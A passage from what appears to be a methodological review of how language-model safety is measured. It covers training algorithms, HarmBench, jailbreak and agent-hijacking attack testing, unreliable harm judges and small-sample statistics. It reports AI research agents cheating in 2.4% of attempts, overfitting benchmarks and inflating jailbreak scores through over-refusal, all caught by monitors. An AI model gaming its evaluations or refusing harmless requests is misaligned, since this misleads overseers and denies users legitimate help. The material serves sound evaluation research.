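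Llama-3.1-70B labeled false acceptances on harmful prompts and false refusals on ordinary ones. A false acceptance is an answer that gives inappropriate or hazardous information. In a separate check, people agreed with its safety judgments 98.4% of the time. The table gives false acceptance rates at the less random of two sampling settings.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF, same source as training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
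|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

On the 700 BeaverTails prompts, which come from the same source as the training data, the four algorithms' safety scores were within six points of each other, but on the 1,000 DataAdvisor prompts they were almost 50 points apart. With this many prompts, differences that large can't be sampling noise. Testing only on BeaverTails would have suggested that all four algorithms work well, even though models trained with ORPO and KTO still answered many unfamiliar harmful requests.

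This is strong evidence that algorithms trained on the same data can differ in safety, but weaker evidence about which algorithm is safest. DPO did best on two of the test sets and PPO on the third. The algorithms also used different settings, and the paper describes tuning only for PPO. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model because false refusals rose steeply when the model moved too far. KTO's β was 0.5 and DPO's was 0.1, which probably kept the KTO model closer to its unsafe starting model. In the β-DPO paper, raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate by nine points. Some of KTO's weakness here could therefore come from its settings.

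*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks when researchers tune it carefully and train the model on its own fresh responses.

No algorithm's false refusal rate exceeded 2.2% at this sampling setting, but Janiak and colleagues measured these rates on general instructions, few of which look dangerous. Lyu and Rahmani's models refused about 41% of harmless prompts chosen because they resembled unsafe ones, so a low rate on ordinary instructions doesn't rule out over-refusal. The rates also depend partly on the quality of the reference responses, because the judge marked each response as better than, worse than or equal to a reference. The paper treats BeaverTails as unfamiliar, but the dataset's labels come from the same project as PKU-SafeRLHF. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that safety data clearly unlike the training data are hard to find.

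### Does HarmBench measure one trait?

Even when the data, settings and base model are controlled, a single score may combine several kinds of behaviour. Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for a single trait of "harmful refusal", a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They started with four datasets in HELM Safety that might measure it. On three, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to study. They analysed the fourth, HarmBench, where the average was 67%.

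Their first test used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form here, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ( a (θ − b) )

θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different levels of the trait. If one trait explains the results, a single θ for each model should predict which items it passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted models with one or more traits to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%.

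The best one-trait version had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with three separate traits, for direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, reduced this to 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. A version with seven traits, one for each subject area, did about as well as the three-trait version.

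Much of the evidence for a second trait comes from HarmBench's 100 copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized the lyric, which has little to do with recognizing danger. When Stewart and colleagues removed these items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five splits of the data, but the second trait reduced the error only from 0.293 to 0.278. This raised the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%. The case against a single trait is therefore strong for HarmBench as a whole but much weaker for its other 300 items.

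The second test checked whether a model's developer made a difference. If refusal is the only trait involved, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall refusal level should be equally likely to pass any given item. They weren't on 13 of the 398 usable items. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately within each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. This suggests that most of the apparent differences between developers came from combining different kinds of request into one score. But the matching used the same items as the test, so it could also have hidden real differences. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones.

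The audit compared finished models from many developers, so it doesn't show how a new algorithm would change one model, but it does show how a method paper could misread a HarmBench score. Suppose an algorithm cuts the failure rate on the 100 copyright items from 60% to 20% and changes nothing else. The overall failure rate on all 400 items falls by ten percentage points, and the paper reports a large gain in safety, although the model is as likely as before to explain how to make a weapon.

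### Controls that separate the explanations

A method paper can test most of these explanations with a few additional comparisons.

| Possible explanation | Comparison to add | Result that favours the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses more of everything | Closely matched safe prompts, and the old model with a cautious system prompt | Less harm without more refusals of safe requests |
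| Its general ability changed | Tests of ability before and after training | Less harm with ability unchanged |
| It had better data | The old algorithm trained on the same data | The new algorithm still does better |
| It had better tuning or a lucky run | Equal tuning effort for both algorithms, and several training runs of each | A gap larger than the variation between runs |
| One kind of request drives the score | Separate results for each kind | A fall in the harms that the paper names |

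*Safety for Whom?* (2026), which proposes a way to control what a model refuses, reports unsafe content and refusals separately. It uses one classifier to measure unsafe content in responses to several sets of harmful prompts, and another to measure refusals in the same responses. It also reports how often the model refuses the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Readers can then see whether unsafe content fell because the model refused more.

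The data comparison is often the most informative when a paper introduces an algorithm and a dataset together. If QuietPO came with its own dataset, either the algorithm or the dataset could have caused the fall from 12% to 8% harmful responses. To find out which, the team would also need to train DPO on the new data and QuietPO on the old data. If DPO on the new data also reached 8%, and QuietPO on the old data stayed at 12%, the improvement would be due to the dataset.

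## Do results hold under attack, and can the harm judge be trusted?

The controls just described can show that a new algorithm reduced harmful responses to a set of test requests. They don't show whether the reduction would hold under attack, and their results depend on the judge counting harmful responses correctly. The judge is most likely to miscount in attack tests, because attacks often produce strange responses that are hard to judge.

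### What an attack success rate counts

The main result of an attack test is usually the attack success rate, the share of altered harmful requests that the judge marks as fulfilled. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests each, first as written, to give a baseline, and then altered by known attacks. An automated judge marked 11.08% of the responses as harmful at baseline and 18.65% under attack. For requests about violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

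The definition doesn't settle how many tries an attacker gets per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that papers count this differently, and that the difference can decide the result. In a 2023 comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new attack could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. If each response has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is

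1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also collected 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests from a small Llama 2 model. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one response a success. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model succeeded on 88% of requests with a similar number of tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, but most of that attack's apparent success could have come from making many tries.

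### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The MLCommons test is fixed. Maple and colleagues took their attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and chose the settings that worked best on three existing models. They didn't adjust the attacks to each model they tested, which an adaptive test would require. Some tests fall between fixed and adaptive. Those in *DOG-DPO*, for example, include an automated search that produces new prompts, but nobody redesigned the search to get around the new training method.

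A low rate of harmful responses on a fixed test supports the test-set harm claim that the model rarely responds harmfully to these requests altered in these ways. It doesn't support an attack-resistance claim, because a real attacker can use attacks that aren't on the list and needs only one that works. A high rate is much more informative, since it shows that the model is vulnerable to known attacks.

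Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave harmful responses less often under attack than when given the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, the judge may have failed to understand the responses, or the models may have recognized the attacks. Only recognizing the attacks is a form of resistance, and it might fail against an alteration the model doesn't recognize. A model that is safe because it can't understand an altered request could become less safe as it gets more capable.

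CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that fixed and adaptive tests gave different results for agent hijacking, where an attacker tries to take control of what an AI agent does. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor did. But when CAISI developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the measured attack success rate rose dramatically, so the improvement on old attacks was a poor guide to robustness against new ones.

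*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them, in both language models and the image classifiers discussed earlier. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) attributes these failures mainly to a lack of adaptive testing before publication, and reports that most work on defences for AI agents still uses fixed tests.

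Training on known attacks can inflate a defence's results on a fixed test. R2D2, a defence trained against one automated attack, also held up fairly well against others with a similar objective, but it remained vulnerable to one that worked differently. Testing R2D2 only on the first group would have given good evidence of safety against those attacks but overstated its resistance overall.

### Four places where noise enters

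The R2D2 example comes from *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in which Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that safety evaluations of language models are unreliable. They trace the problem through choosing prompts, searching for attacks, generating responses and judging them.

Commonly used test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and papers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. When two methods are each tested on 150 prompts and have rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance. Over-refusal tests can also be too small to distinguish two models. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, OpenAI's o1 avoided over-refusal on about 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 222, according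 to Beyer and colleagues' reading of a published chart. That difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A larger set of prompts doesn't help if they aren't requests a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that a published study had classed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be clearly acceptable. If a model answers either of the acceptable prompts, the study wrongly counts that as a successful attack.

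**Attack search.** Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same Llama 3.1 model with several reasonable versions of the code and settings, and the success rate varied from 71% to 85%. Each version used only 100 prompts, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The effect was clearer in a second experiment, on a Llama 2 model, where one mishandled formatting character lowered the success rate from 91% to 63%.

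Errors like this are hard to notice because the attack still runs and often still succeeds. They usually weaken the attack and make the model look safer, which is what the inventors of a new safety method hope for. Attacks also take a lot of compute. One standard attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, so researchers have a strong incentive to use few prompts or stop early.

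**Responses.** Most attack tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Real chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a model that passes a greedy test may still give harmful responses to some users. Beyer and colleagues base this point on earlier work, not their own measurements. Results also depend on how successful attacks are counted. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with one response per request stayed near 20% at most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses varied much more between the same settings.

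Sampling more responses per request also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and a model gives 100 harmless responses to the same request. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge flags at least one, and the test then counts the attack as successful.

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and compared two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million responses. StrongREJECT defines success more strictly and, as expected, gave lower success rates. The gap between the judges varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, so the choice of judge can affect comparisons between models. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Method papers make this kind of comparison, between models with the same base and different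 later training.

At least one judge in this experiment was wrong in a way that depended on the model, but there were no human labels to show which judge was right.

Beyer and colleagues also give counterarguments, saying that small tests need fewer resources and are good enough when the effect is large. That seems right for some of the results described earlier. SafeDPO's 45-point reduction in harm for Gemma-2 is too big for noise of this kind to explain, though such noise could explain QuietPO's four-point reduction.

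### An audit of four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human raters. Its corresponding author is Leo Schwinn, whose arguments about attack testing appeared earlier. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, directly and through four kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people for the other 4,272. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time about whether a response was harmful.

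They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%.

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, and it also varied with the topic and the individual request. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the largest Gemma model. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but the researchers chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so the figure would probably be lower on new responses.

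A different cutoff for "harmful" wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers calculated how often JailJudge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Combining judges didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were usually wrong.

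These results are less damning than the title suggests, because the researchers tested the judges only on responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. They did this to avoid paying people to read and label a huge number of plain refusals. A normal test would also include many easy cases. For example, if a judge is right on all 900 plain refusals in a set of 1,000 responses and on 55 of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95.5%.

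The high figure would still offer little reassurance about the success rate, which depends mostly on the 100 difficult responses. The audit is good evidence that judges are unreliable on those difficult responses, but only weak evidence about their accuracy across a whole test.

The selection also makes the audit much better at measuring false alarms than missed harms. Nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the audit can't show how many there were or rule out that judges also make some models look too safe.

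False alarms were very common in the labelled set. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless ones (78.4%), but its text swaps the percentages and gives 78% as the harmful share. That can't be right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each step up the scale from 1 to 5, so the two harmless levels must contain at least 40% of the responses.

When people checked the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, they judged nearly four in five to be harmless. Their bar for harm wasn't especially high, since they counted instructions for a harmful act as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. But the figure isn't StrongREJECT's error rate in an ordinary test, because some of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave it many more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

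### Judges that agree with people

The case for trusting judges rests on results like those in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), published six months after the audit. Mu tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The first, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, including refusals, from four older models under five attacks. Three people labelled each response. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human label 88.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5%, and JADES, a newer judge, 92.3%.

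The second set, JailMeter-Eva, leaves out refusals, which should make it harder. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, of which people labelled 73 as successful attacks. JADES was right on 95.2% and StrongREJECT on 93.0%. Accuracy is a generous measure here because a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks. The reported scores imply that this share was about 87% for JADES and 81% for StrongREJECT.

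Mu and the audit measured different things, which may explain why their results look incompatible. They even used different versions of the StrongREJECT judge. The audit used a small model trained for the task, while Mu gave StrongREJECT's written scoring rules to a much larger model. The HarmBench classifier is a better comparison because both used the released version. It was right 88.3% of the time on JailbreakQR, where many responses are easy to judge, and close to half the time on the audit's balanced set, which had no cases that StrongREJECT rated safe. The two sets also had different models, attacks and labelling rules, so how the cases were selected may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

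Mu's figures are also limited because both sets are small and in English, and each comes from a paper that also proposed one of the judges. JADES comes from the same paper as JailbreakQR, although it also did best on the other set. A more important limit for method papers is that neither the sets nor the audit includes responses from a model trained with a new safety algorithm. The audit's researchers warn that some defences produce unusual text that could be even harder to judge.

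The MLCommons results show that a judge's error rate can differ greatly between sets of responses. On 859 responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. If it had made errors at the same rates in the benchmark, even a model that never gave a harmful response would have had a measured harm rate of 37.9%. The average measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled set.

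### Correcting a success rate

The audit's researchers propose a simple correction for false alarms. A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that people also consider harmful, and

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

Suppose a judge labels an attack successful on 60 of 100 requests, and people find that half of those 60 responses were harmful. The judge's precision is 0.5, so the corrected success rate is 30%. In one of the audit's examples, this correction moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place.

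The correction only removes false alarms. To estimate the true rate, researchers also have to divide by the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. If the judge in the example flags 80% of them, the true rate is 37.5% instead of 30%. Researchers can't get that share from the audit, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rated safe.

The correction can also go too far when an attack gets many tries. If the judge flags three responses to the same request, and each independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is harmful, so multiplying by 0.5 would underestimate how often the attack succeeds. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

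The judge's precision has to be measured separately for each model, even if its error rates are the same for all of them. For example, a judge might catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If the old model responds harmfully to 30% of requests, the judge flags 34% of its responses, with a precision of 79%. If the new model responds harmfully to 5%, the judge flags 14%, and its precision falls to 32% because there are fewer harmful responses to catch and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. Multiplying the new model's 14% by the old model's precision would give a corrected rate of 11%, more than twice the true 5%.

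In this example, the judge also makes the new algorithm look less effective than it is. The true rate fell by 25 points, but the reported rate fell by 20. A paper's reported improvement can therefore be too small if its judge is equally inaccurate on both models.

Small human checks can be useful, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues suggest having people check about 100 outputs from each new method. If the judge flagged all 100 as harmful and people find that half of them are, the judge's precision is 50%, plus or minus about ten points. A reported rate of 60% would then be corrected to between 24% and 36%.

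### When the judge decides which method is safer

Errors that differ between models are more dangerous than errors that affect both equally. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate in terms of the true rate, α:

expected rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both respond harmfully half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each model's responses, yet the reported harm rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses and flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and flags 16% for the second. A single accuracy figure for the judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

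The same thing could have produced QuietPO's result. The table shows how the judge could have flagged 60 of the DPO model's 500 responses and 40 of QuietPO's even if the two models were equally harmful. It also shows how QuietPO could look worse than DPO even if it were much safer.

| Model | Truly harmful responses | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
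| DPO | 50 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| QuietPO, with harms that are harder to spot | 50 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| QuietPO, with refusals that the judge misreads | 25 | 22 | 43 | 65 |

Multiplying by precision fixes only one of these errors. It lowers the DPO model's count from 60 to 45 and the count in the last row from 65 to 22, which correctly shows that QuietPO is safer there. In the middle row, it lowers QuietPO's count from 40 to 36, so QuietPO still looks safer than DPO even though both models gave 50 harmful responses. People would have to read some of the responses that the judge passed to find this error.

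Both unequal false alarms and changed conclusions have occurred in practice. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges raise more false alarms for models trained with a defence called circuit breakers than for ordinary models, which would make the defence look less effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another finding, that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models.

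The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much a judge's errors can matter. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. Beyer and colleagues calculated that chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large (p ≈ 0.004). But OpenAI also had people check the responses, and they rated 92% of o1's and 90% of Claude's as safe, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated the safety of both models, Claude's by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5. OpenAI's paper also had larger internal tests to support its conclusion, whereas an academic method paper often has only the public test and the judge.

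## How much a clean test result can rule out

Suppose QuietPO's team sends the new model 100 harmful requests, and a judge that makes no mistakes rates all 100 responses harmless. The model could still respond harmfully to 3% of such requests, because a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of answering 100 requests without a failure.

### No failures in 100 tries

If a model fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of n clean tries in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

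p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean tries | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 67% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a single failure in 100 tries is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

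SafeDPO had two clean results. GPT-5.1 labeled none of its responses to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts as harmful, but the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. GPT-4 labeled none of its responses to about 3,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF as harmful, which lowers the limit to 0.1%. That limit applies only to how often GPT-4 would label a response harmful. People rated only 94.3% of a sample of SafeDPO's responses as safe, so the true rate of harm was probably much higher.

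Rare failures matter because a popular chatbot gets many requests. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, a test with 100 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries. Testing alone would take about three billion tries without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a billion, the aviation standard that Navaie cites.

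Small tests also can't reliably compare two methods that both rarely fail. If two equally safe models each answer 100 requests and fail twice in total, both failures will come from the same model about half the time. When both come from the old model, an abstract can truthfully report that the new algorithm eliminated harmful responses on the test, even though the new model is no safer.

Win rates have a similar problem. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points if each comparison is counted as a win or a loss. β-DPO's gain over DPO on Mistral is 2.6 points, which is within that margin. The difference between the two methods could be more precise than either win rate because both answered the same prompts, but readers can't tell how much more precise unless the paper reports its margin of error.

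### Repeating prompts and training runs

All of these figures assume that the tries are independent, so that a failure on one prompt doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Test sets often violate this assumption because their designers write a few scenarios and then produce many versions of each. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. A standard correction is

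effective number of tries = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 100 prompts are ten versions each of ten scenarios and ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 18 independent prompts, and a clean test leaves room for a failure rate of 15%. If ρ is 1, they are worth ten, and the limit is 26%.

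In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner require each benchmark to have at least 25 independently graded items. If a benchmark is built from templates, they count its underlying scenarios instead of its rows. Sampling many responses to each prompt gives a better estimate of how the model handles those prompts, but no information about the ones the test leaves out.

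Training runs also need repeating, because a method paper makes a claim about an algorithm but usually tests only one or a few of the models that the algorithm produced. Suppose one training run in five produces an unsafe model. A team that trains one model has an 80% chance of missing the problem, however many prompts it uses, and would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe model. If five runs, the number that Lyu and Rahmani used, all came out clean, the share of runs that produce an unsafe model could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

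The variation between runs can be larger than the effect researchers want to measure. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their experimental setup to see which ones mattered and ran each condition once. The scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, but they treated the ranking as only suggestive because repeated runs of a single condition had differed by more than the gaps between conditions.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

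The 3/n limit applies only to requests like those in the test. To support an ordinary-use claim, researchers also need to know how often people make such requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests a simple calculation:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Yu and colleagues apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They take the model's refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the share of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

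Two of the four rows in their main table don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, the table gives about 11,500 answered requests per million queries, but its inputs give about 1,500. For sexual content, it gives 1,200, but its inputs give 9,000. An appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and its results do follow from the formula. In the main table, the two rows evidently have each other's refusal rates and results, so the table below uses the appendix's refusal rates.

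| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The correction strengthens Yu and colleagues' point. All four refusal rates are above 80%, but the model would answer about a thousand times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, mostly because people make far more sexual requests.

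Yu and colleagues write that this weighting "preserves model rankings", which is true within one category but can fail when a paper combines categories. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% across the four kinds of request, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 82.9%. After weighting, Opus would answer about 20,000 such requests per million queries and Llama 13,700, because Opus refused fewer of the sexual ones. A simple average over categories can therefore give a higher score to the model that would answer more of these requests in ordinary use.

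The same calculation shows that QuietPO's result is weak evidence about safety for ordinary users. If one real query in a thousand asks for help with a crime, the fall from 12% to 8% would prevent 40 harmful responses per million queries. If 5% of queries are about health, and QuietPO raises the rate of dangerous answers to those queries by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 50 harmful responses per million. The model would then do more harm overall despite improving on the test.

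These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that the test's prompts resemble what users ask within each category, and AIR 2024's requests may be more extreme than typical ones in WildChat. The formula also counts every request the model didn't refuse as a harmful exposure, even though a model can answer some of them safely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat isn't a representative sample of users and don't present the results as precise.

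### How bad each failure is

Because some failures do much more damage than others, Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying the failure rate and the prevalence by a third number for severity. As an illustration, they estimate the yearly legal cost of copyright failures for a service with a thousand daily users:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests under known jailbreaks | 0.6% |
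| Share of real queries that look like jailbreaks | 1% |
| Share of alleged infringements that end up in court | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Typical damages award | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives about $14,000, which Yu and colleagues round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because it treats every jailbreak as a copyright request.

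The estimate is also too low for a reason that matters more for safety. The formula requires the average award, but $31,591 is the median of a very uneven distribution that extends into the millions. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the median, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. When a few cases cause most of the harm, an estimate based on typical failures can miss most of it, and a small test is unlikely to include any of the worst cases.

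Financial losses at least share a common scale, which other harms lack. To test how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, Yu and colleagues took four severity levels from a clinical assessment and had experts assign them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for good support in 12.5% of responses. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because teenagers have roughly 20 times as many conversations on ChatGPT as on Claude.

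This figure could help a regulator decide which product to examine first, but it would be misleading for comparing the models. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so Claude's responses did worse per conversation once severity and the size of each shortfall were counted. The pass/fail rate did not show this difference. These numbers all depend on rough guesses about usage and on an LLM judge that matched an expert's exact ratings on 77% of 30 responses, so they are more useful for demonstrating the method than as findings about the two products.

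### Picking the best of many variants

A paper's statistics usually assume that the researchers tested only one version of their algorithm. Suppose QuietPO's team tried 150 versions, each with the same true harm rate as DPO, 12%, and published the one with the lowest measured rate. With 500 requests, each measurement would typically be off by about 1.5 points. The lowest of the 150 would be around 8% on average, which is what the team reported. In practice the effect would usually be smaller, because versions tested on the same prompts tend to fail on the same ones.

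Chen and colleagues tried roughly 150 versions per problem in their study, which they did in an Anthropic fellowship programme. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

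share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean drops to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, so a large gain on one can't make up for a loss on another.

When the researchers let a team of agents optimize for only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Luck doesn't explain this result, because the researchers retrained the winning model before measuring it. But the improvement was specific to that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap.

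In a repeat of this experiment with jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents were given one benchmark each. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winning method produced an average change close to zero on the refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't optimized for.

Method papers routinely use each of these benchmarks as evidence. A team that adjusts its algorithm until the HarmBench score looks good is doing by hand what these agents did, and its final score could be just as specific to HarmBench. The agents worked with small models and short training runs, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

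Some of the best scores came from refusing more requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, well below the required minimum of 58%.

### How the study looked for overfitting and cheating

Chen and colleagues never showed the agents any test examples. They also kept one benchmark per problem hidden, in an account that the agents' software couldn't read. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark.

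For further tests, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. That choice biased the hidden score upward, so they needed a test that had played no part in any selection. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem. This is much stronger evidence than the leaderboard scores, which they say are biased upward because each is the best of about 150 noisy results.

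The audits also suggest that moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top improved safety little. On deception, where a lower Petri score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two problems, so they leave open whether the gains level off.

Chen and colleagues' check on general ability gave a clean result that rules out very little. They rejected a method only if its score was clearly below the original model's, and every winner passed. But scores for following instructions fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Method papers that report "no significant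 loss" of helpfulness may have the same problem.

To prevent cheating, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agents also had to write up each method before seeing its results, so they couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A second check of the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). That rate is a minimum, since the check could have missed some cases.

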